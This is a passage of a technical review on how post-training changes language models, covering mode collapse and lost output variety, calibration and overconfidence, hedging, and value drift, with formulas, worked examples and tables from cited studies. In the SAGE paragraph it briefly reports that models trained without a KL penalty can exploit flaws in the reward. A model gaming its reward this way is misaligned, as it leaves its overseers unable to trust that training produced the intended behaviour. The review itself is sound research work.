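Tests of ability also miss changes in what a model does by default. A model trained to hedge might stop doing so without being asked, but still hedge perfectly on request. This concerns whether the model's values persist rather than whether its skills do.

The question-by-question method could measure the loss of demonstrated abilities directly. A developer would run the same test on the pretrained model, the SFT model and the final model, and count the questions that only the SFT model got right. The pretrained model would need solved examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 had on DROP, so that errors caused by an unfamiliar format don't count as missing abilities.

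## What happens to the variety of answers

Post-training usually makes a model's answers to any one prompt more alike. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the answers concentrate on a few kinds even though many would be acceptable. Developers intend some of this narrowing, because a model that no longer makes mistakes gives fewer kinds of answer. Both SFT and preference optimization can reduce variety, and in the model family with the most detailed measurements, SFT reduced it more.

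### How a small lead in reward becomes a large one

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this ratio implies. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better answer ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, so perfect training would produce a model that gives only one answer.

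Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 0.1 means that raters prefer the answer only 52.5% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer over the other by the raters' odds of preferring it, but a small $\beta$ makes the model give that answer almost every time.

Suppose an SFT model uses three plots for stories about the sea, and a reward model scores them almost equally. The last row of the table gives the effective number of plots, which is the number of equally likely plots that would produce the same rate of repetition.

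| Plot | Reward | After SFT | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipwreck | 1.00 | 50% | 48% | 33% | 0.01% |
| Smugglers | 1.05 | 30% | 30% | 32% | 1% |
| Lighthouse | 1.10 | 20% | 21% | 35% | 99% |
| Effective number of plots | | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Reward training can increase variety, as it does here at $\beta = 0.1$, where the rarer plots' slightly higher rewards make up for their lower starting probabilities. Two answers become equally likely when $\beta$ equals the gap in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. For the shipwreck and the lighthouse, that is $0.1/\log 2.5$, or about 0.11. When $\beta$ is well below this value, the model produces the lighthouse plot most of the time.

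### Equally good answers

When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of variety too, because they require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which is a stricter standard than preserving what SFT taught. If variety is measured only by these ratios, reward training has removed none of what the SFT model had among its correct answers.

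The result changes if developers drop the KL penalty, as many do in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. The logarithm of the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

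where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the full reward, but A gets four times the push because it comes up four times as often. By the time failures have fallen to 5%, A is about 14 times as common as B, and B has become rarer than it was at the start. This would help explain why correct solutions to mathematics problems can lose probability during such training.

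Sinha and colleagues say that the same drift occurs with a KL penalty. This claim seems too strong, because the penalty changes the objective, and the best solution to the new objective keeps the ratio at four to one.

### An early comparison on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarize Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries per post from each version of the model for 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning. The two versions did not differ meaningfully on a test of whether their summaries contradicted or implied one another. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, which suggests the model had drifted toward a general style.

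The same comparison on instruction following also found no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better than long answers. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts most measures of variety.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also reduced their variety further. This is hard to reconcile with the exact solution, which returns to the SFT model once the penalty is strong enough. Either the penalties tested were too weak, or training stopped well short of that solution.

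### Variety through the stages of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence. It covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after each training stage. The reasoning version, Think, and the Instruct version both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

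The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which covered summaries, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested questions, and they removed Think's reasoning before comparing its answers. They used four measures:

- Lexical variety counts distinct sequences of words, adjusted for length.
- Semantic variety converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between vectors.
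- Logical variety uses a classifier to judge whether answers contradict or imply one another.
- The Vendi score uses the same vectors as semantic variety to estimate how many really different answers the 16 contain.

The table shows the average change in semantic variety at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
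| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, where variety had already dropped to 38% of the base level. Instruct's own SFT raised it to 62%, and DPO then removed 23 points, nearly all of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data, since Think's demonstrations came from two related models and Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. They also suggest that DPO reduced Think's variety only slightly because little was left.

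The average hides large differences between tasks. Instruct's semantic variety scores on six of the tasks are below. A score of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning.

| Task | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
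| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

DPO reduced variety mostly on summaries, code prediction and some reasoning tasks. On stories, contested questions and users' requests, which matter more for character, most of the variety was lost before DPO began. So a developer worried that preference training will make Olmo 3's conversation monotonous should look at the demonstrations first.

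Lexical variety stayed level or rose on many tasks while semantic variety fell, so measures of wording alone would have missed the change. In Think's stories, lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which means the model used more varied language to tell more similar stories. Logical variety fell much less than semantic variety. On contested questions, Instruct's logical score dropped only from 1.09 to 0.95, while its semantic score fell by 78%. Some of the lost semantic variety may therefore have been in topic or format rather than opinion.

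Writing out its reasoning before answering could itself make a model's answers less varied, so the researchers also tested Think with reasoning switched off. They conclude that this restores no variety on any task, but in their own results, the semantic variety of its Reddit post summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The added variety may not have been useful, since the quality of the model's news summaries dropped sharply without reasoning.

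These results come from one model family at one size. The two lines differ in both their data and their starting points, so the study can't establish that broader demonstrations caused Instruct's recovery. The reinforcement learning relied mainly on verifiable rewards, so we can't infer the effects of RLHF from the small effects of that stage. RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because it had learned less. It solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

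An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also followed models through each stage and found that SFT and reward training affected different kinds of variety. Which stage affects variety most therefore depends on how variety is measured, as well as on the data.

### How much of the loss is mistakes

When a model stops giving wrong answers, it loses variety that nobody wants. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. The drop in variety that remains among correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing mistakes.

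| Task | Genuine narrowing | Removal of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% | over 90% |

The programming figures may overstate variety because the vectors come from a tool built for ordinary text. When the researchers compared the programs' structure, Think's correct solutions still looked fairly similar.

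When a model's answers really do become less varied, users gain less from sampling several and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, taking the most common answer raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but 16 nearly identical answers also provide little more evidence than one. On TruthfulQA, the method lowered accuracy for every model because the models kept repeating the same misconception.

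The same calculation can't be done for contested questions and stories because they have no answer key. A language model judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but it judged the stories one at a time.

### SFT imitates the spread it is shown

Training on demonstrations greatly reduces variety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, attribute this to the SFT loss. If a demonstration contains "I like coffee", training raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers that of every alternative, including "tea". The loss keeps pushing in this direction until "coffee" has all the probability. It would balance the two words if the data contained enough examples of each, but most SFT datasets have only one answer per prompt.

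More recent work finds no built-in tendency toward more or less variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide how often two independent model answers to the same prompt match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the people it imitates, and a higher ratio means that it is less varied. They fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large social surveys, in which many people had answered each question.

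Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to it, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey early in fine-tuning, and then recovered. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two started less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

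Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching rates can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]}$, where $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's. This divergence is the model's demonstration loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach. An excess loss of 0.01 nats limits the difference to 10 percentage points. The bound is useful for survey answers of a word or two, but over 100 tokens an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat, which raises the limit to 100 percentage points and makes the bound useless.

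These results fit the Olmo 3 measurements if the demonstrations in Think's SFT varied little. They came from two teacher models whose answers were probably already much alike. Think lost most of the base model's variety, but it may have closely matched the variety of its demonstrations. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure that variety, so this is a guess.

### Taking the other side on request

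A model can have a narrow default and still give other answers when a user asks for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training that narrows the default also weakens this ability, which they call steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. They trained separate copies of each model toward each end of each dimension.

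The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. With all three methods, the side favored in training came to dominate the model's default answers, and the model became worse at choosing the other side's answer when a prompt described that side and told it to answer accordingly. Both effects carried over to questions about work and family, which the training had left out. A weaker KL penalty increased the loss of steerability under both RLHF and DPO.

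The loss appeared later in training for free-text answers. At some checkpoints, a model could no longer pick the other side's answer from two options but could still argue for that side in its own words. With more training, it lost much of that ability too.

A model might fail because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but refuses to give it. To separate these cases, the researchers described a view and asked the model only which of two answers expressed it. Most of the steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed this test, so refusal explains only a small share of them.

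They then took the final Llama-3.1 models, whose steerability had dropped almost to zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their default from earlier training. The fast recovery suggests the models hadn't lost their knowledge of the other view. They may just have learned to pick one kind of answer whatever the question asked. The two kinds of prompt were also worded similarly, which probably made the recovery easier.

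By design, every training example in most runs favored the same side, and the training data contained only these questions. Ordinary post-training mixes many aims and kinds of prompt, so it should reduce steerability less. But the experiment shows that a developer can't infer steerability from a model's default answers, and that demonstrations can damage steerability as readily as preferences can.

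### When narrowing is a loss

A developer who wants a model to have a consistent character needs it to be predictable in some respects. If the model warns users about financial risk in 80% of its answers, raising that to 100% reduces variety and improves the model. It could still vary its examples, openings and phrasing without seeming to change character.

A model meant to represent many people, such as one that simulates survey respondents, should reproduce minority opinions and even common mistakes at their true frequency, so any change in the spread of its answers is an error. But few developers want an assistant to preserve every difference among the people who wrote its demonstrations. Among 40 contractors, some will be chattier or more cautious than others, and the mix depends on who happened to be hired.

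Contested questions are harder to judge. A model may need some default when it has no information about the user, and Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow one can be useful if the user can override it. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat until the user says they are vegan. The loss of steerability is more clearly harmful, because even a model that expresses firm views should be able to help a student prepare the other side of a debate. The exceptions are requests the developer wants the model to decline.

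A single variety score can't distinguish between these cases. A developer could adapt the method that separated right answers from wrong ones by having a judge mark which answers show the intended trait, then measuring variety among those answers alone. Ideally, nearly all the answers would show the trait but differ in most other ways.

### Ways to keep variety

Gathering demonstrations from more sources, as Karouzos and colleagues recommend, may not be enough by itself to keep answers varied. Instruct had broader data than Think and gave more varied answers after SFT, but it ended with slightly less variety.

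Another option is to change the SFT loss. GEM, proposed by Li, Chen and colleagues, raises the probability of the demonstrated word only until it is the model's most likely word, and takes that probability mainly from whichever word is currently most likely. "Tea" would therefore keep most of its probability. With Llama-3.1-8B, GEM matched ordinary SFT on standard tests and did better when users could sample many answers, by 5 points in chat and 8 in programming. It also reduced the alignment tax by 83%.

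For reward training, GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The bonus is just large enough to make every answer above a chosen reward threshold equally likely, so the model would tell each of the three sea stories a third of the time. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. But equal shares don't match the demonstrators' proportions either, and the bonus may favor an answer that is rare only because its phrasing is odd.

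Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often that outcome appears among the sampled answers, which makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. This suits tasks where the reward has a natural zero, such as the reward for leaving a problem unsolved. Rewards learned from preference pairs have no natural zero, because adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. With this method, though, adding 100 would make all the probabilities nearly equal.

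Researchers disagree about whether to replace the KL penalty. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a different measure of distance from the reference model can protect variety in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, in effect, that the strength of the penalty and the spread of rewards matter more than the type of penalty. The sea stories partly support both views. If the penalty averages over the reference model's answers instead of the new model's, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the lighthouse plot gets 89% rather than 99%, and the other plots keep 5% or 6% each. At $\beta = 0.001$, the lighthouse plot gets 99% again. This version of the penalty has the same effect as continued SFT on the reference model's own answers, so joint training on demonstrations should protect variety in a similar way.

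*SAGE* keeps the penalty for diverging from the reference model but adjusts that model where it is uncertain, so the penalty no longer favors the most common ways of reasoning. According to the paper, removing the penalty altogether can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward.

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which, unlike these methods, lets a developer choose which views should stay common. The developer states how often each side of a question should appear, a language model judges the answers, and training penalizes departures from the target. In theory, the best solution changes only how often each side appears and leaves the mix of answers within each side as RLHF would have made it. Suppose RLHF alone would take one side 95% of the time and the developer wants an even split. With equal weight on both aims, the model would take that side 81% of the time.

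In two small tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension while a reward pushed them toward one side of a second. To reduce the sampling needed, the method compares the target with answers pooled across many prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on family questions and the other on work questions.

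## What happens to calibration

When post-training concentrates probability on one answer, the model's confidence in that answer rises. Calibration measures how closely such confidence matches how often the model is correct. Researchers mostly agree that finished chat models are overconfident, but they disagree about how much preference optimization contributes.

### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

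$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$.

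A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. The model in this example gets 64 of its 100 answers right, so if it claimed 64% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero. But its confidence would no longer help anyone spot the mistakes. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness would score 0.5, and this model scores 0.58. ECE also falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if it stays just as sure of its remaining mistakes.

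*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between the confidence computed from a model's token probabilities, the confidence it states in words (such as "I am 80% sure"), and behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer. Users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities.

### Early results that disagree

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the pretrained model was well calibrated but that RLHF made its calibration worse. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with small open models.

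Three papers differ on which part of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions and answers. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) finds that post-training as a whole consistently harms calibration under strict conditions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the harm to preference optimization.

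| | Models | Tests | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Next words, facts, MMLU | Base, SFT, RLHF | ECE generally rose with SFT, with no significant rise after RLHF |
| Oh and Hwang | Seven, with 7 to 72 billion parameters | Five multiple-choice benchmarks | Base, finished | ECE fell in some cases, but a stricter measure of error rose in all |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks | Finished, repaired | ECE of 14.22% to 20.10%, cut to 2.39% to 6.51% |

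Zhu and colleagues' use of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, weakens their evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration, because LoRA limited the damage in their own SFT experiments. In SFT, training on answers written by a GPT model did more damage than training on conversations written by volunteers, and the damage usually grew with each pass through the data.

Oh and Hwang's stricter measure covers the probability of every option, not only the one the model chose. For example, Llama-3-8B's ECE on humanities questions fell after post-training, but its error on the stricter measure did not. When they used the stricter measure and read confidence from the option's letter instead of its text, post-training worsened calibration in every model and task. But they compared base models only with finished ones, so their results can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference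 training.

Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B chat model partly because its calibration was decent, so an ECE of 14% to 20% isn't typical of preference-trained models.

### Which stage does the damage

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested each Tülu 3 checkpoint separately on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last row below can be calculated from the other two.

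| | Base | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 6.49% | 13.25% | 21.29% | 24.62% |
| Confident and wrong | 0.28% | 1.16% | 2.79% | 3.83% |
| Share of confident answers that were wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

The model's confidence became less reliable at every stage. DPO added the most confident errors, but the error rate among confident answers rose by about four points at both SFT and DPO, so for this model there is little reason to blame one stage more than the other.

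The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the base Llama-3.1-8B (23, 38 and 63), and its tables are inconsistent about whether the chat models were more or less accurate than their base models. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the weights, but their test suggests that the chat format matters a great deal. The base Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors and the chat model made 637, but the chat model made only 108 when they asked it questions without the chat format. The format accounts for about 85% of the increase in that model and about half in Mistral-7B.

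The number of confident errors also depends on the length of training. One pass of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct barely changed it, from 1,615 to 1,630, but after eight passes it was 2,409.

The damage from SFT is surprising in theory. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that ordinary next-word training should produce good calibration. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% right, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its most likely answers, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. SFT minimizes the same kind of loss, but preference optimization does not. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.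 Chat models were not reliably well calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step.

This argument gives reason to expect calibration only on questions like those in the training data, which may explain why results for SFT conflict. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT and the later test used the same seven kinds of question, and the ECE of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.163 to 0.034. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT on the tested tasks greatly improved calibration, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the model overconfident. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on general instructions. A confident demonstration about an obscure film probably teaches a model to sound sure about obscure films, whether or not it can answer correctly.

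In *Know When You're Wrong*, DPO and reinforcement learning both lowered the starting model's ECE, to 0.117 and 0.135 respectively, partly because accuracy rose. AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785 with DPO and hardly changed with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that both methods made confidence less reliable, but their results look bad only in comparison with SFT's. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that later training damages it.

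The ranking of methods also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, using SFT for one and reinforcement learning for another. Before the model began to reason, its confidence after reinforcement learning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.53 after SFT. Once the reasoning was complete, the reinforcement learning model's confidence was more useful than the SFT model's. Voting among only the most confident tenth of solutions raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

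### Why preference training raises confidence

One cause of overconfidence is the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test of reward models and compared two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models trained with PPO or DPO mostly reported confidence scores near the top of the scale, while their SFT versions used a wider range.

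Higher stated confidence didn't always raise ECE. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their Llama3-8B results, ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so it rose from about 98% to nearly 100%.

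Xiao and colleagues argue that preference optimization can concentrate probability so much that a slight preference among raters becomes a near-certain choice by the model. They say this also happens on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

The DPO loss encourages overconfidence because it keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows, however wide the margin already is. Huang and colleagues capped the margin, with a lower cap where the reference model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, their version made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for ordinary DPO. After one pass, it made only 39 fewer, so the cap matters mainly in long runs.

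### Calibrating the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to stop rewarding confidence for its own sake. The first retrains the reward model on preference pairs with confidence scores attached, so that it gives a higher score to the chosen answer when its stated confidence is high and to the rejected answer when its stated confidence is low.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores the rest, and compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

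$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90%. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

When Llama3-8B answered common-sense questions directly, ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.58 in all three cases. The two modified methods apparently lowered the model's stated confidence in general, without making it a better guide to which answers were wrong.

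Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both easier to apply but also limits them. They tie confidence to the reward model's scores or the raters' preferences, so certainty about a popular wrong answer still earns a reward. The adjusted score also favors extreme confidence levels. If an answer has a 70% chance of scoring one point above average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence is 100%, not 70%.

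### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues instead repair the model after preference training, with a short round of SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. This sharply reduces the model's confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises it in right ones. They compare it with temperature scaling, an older method that flattens a model's probabilities by a constant factor and never changes its top answer. The table gives ECE on new questions from the three training benchmarks and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training.

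| ECE (%) | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning calibrated the models best on familiar benchmarks, but temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models on ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling also did better for all four models on the familiar benchmarks when Xiao and colleagues checked the probability of every option, much as Oh and Hwang do with their stricter measure. Fine-tuning had the advantage of also raising accuracy a little.

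A second version also trains on the text of the questions. It raised Tülu 3's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 9%, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. The method groups questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group, and uses the penalty to pull the model's top probability toward that accuracy.

The simpler version did little harm to the quality of conversational answers. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. But the calibration tests all used multiple-choice questions, and a model that assigns sensible probabilities to four answer choices may still sound too sure when it writes a paragraph of advice.

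### What happens to honest hedging

Suppose a developer's demonstrations teach a model to hedge on 40 of every 100 answers. Half of the hedged answers are right, compared with 90% of the rest. After preference training, the model still hedges on 40 answers and gets 74 right overall, but the hedged and unhedged answers are now equally accurate, at 74%. A count of hedges would show no change, but users could no longer use them to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

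Current models seem to have this problem to some degree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models hedged often, but the hedges didn't reliably match the certainty in their probabilities. Asking models to be more cautious is a poor remedy. When Huang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to admit when it didn't know an answer, it made only 5.6% fewer confident errors and lost about 35% of the answers it had confidently got right.

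Demonstrations written by people may never have taught the model to link hedging to accuracy. Writers hedge when they are unsure, but the questions they are unsure about differ from the ones the model gets wrong. The model can learn hedging phrases and the topics where they usually appear without learning to base them on its own uncertainty. A developer could teach the link by sampling the model's answers to each question, measuring how often they are right, and writing hedges that match that accuracy.

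Calibration training before reinforcement learning can have lasting benefits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared training runs with and without supervised calibration beforehand. In the runs without it, ECE improved during reinforcement learning but AUROC got worse, while both were markedly better in the runs that included it. The supervised round led the model to state a wider range of confidence levels, so there were more levels for reinforcement learning to reinforce. But the training was meant to produce good calibration, so these results don't show whether a model would keep its honest hedges when trained on the choices of raters who dislike them.

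Even the hedges a model keeps can become outdated. If later training makes the model right 90% of the time on questions it used to get right half the time, its old hedges will understate its accuracy. A developer can check for both problems by comparing the accuracy of hedged and plain answers after each training stage.

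## Whether values learned from demonstrations survive preference training

A model can keep its abilities and still change the positions it takes on disputed questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these positions through SFT and then preference optimization. They conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values and that ordinary preference data rarely changes them. That conclusion is encouraging for developers who rely on demonstrations, but the paper's own results only partly support it.

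### Stances before and after preference training

The test set has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The researchers drew them from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. At each checkpoint, a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A change of 0.10 in a topic's average roughly means that one answer in ten changed stance. In a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time.

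The experiments used four base models, two from Llama-3 and two from Qwen-3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each SFT run used either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. After SFT on WildChat, Llama-3 3B gave neutral answers about immigration far more often, an increase of 0.38, nearly all of which occurred in the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, the same model's neutral answers hardly changed, but its supportive ones rose by 0.15.

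The models reproduced the stances in their training data. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on these topics were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. These are the changes they report for UltraFeedback on three topics.

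| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, supportive | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, supportive | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action, supportive | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the PPO shift on abortion but not the SimPO shift on climate action, which at 0.27 is nearly twice the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine cases. The table seems to describe the Llama-3 3B model trained on WildChat. If so, SimPO removed almost half of the neutrality that SFT had added on immigration.

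One likely reason is that much of this neutrality consisted of refusals. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers sorted, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed both sides. Judges who reward helpfulness would probably prefer most answers to a refusal. Some developers might welcome that change, but one who had deliberately taught a model to stay out of political disputes would not.

### The value gap

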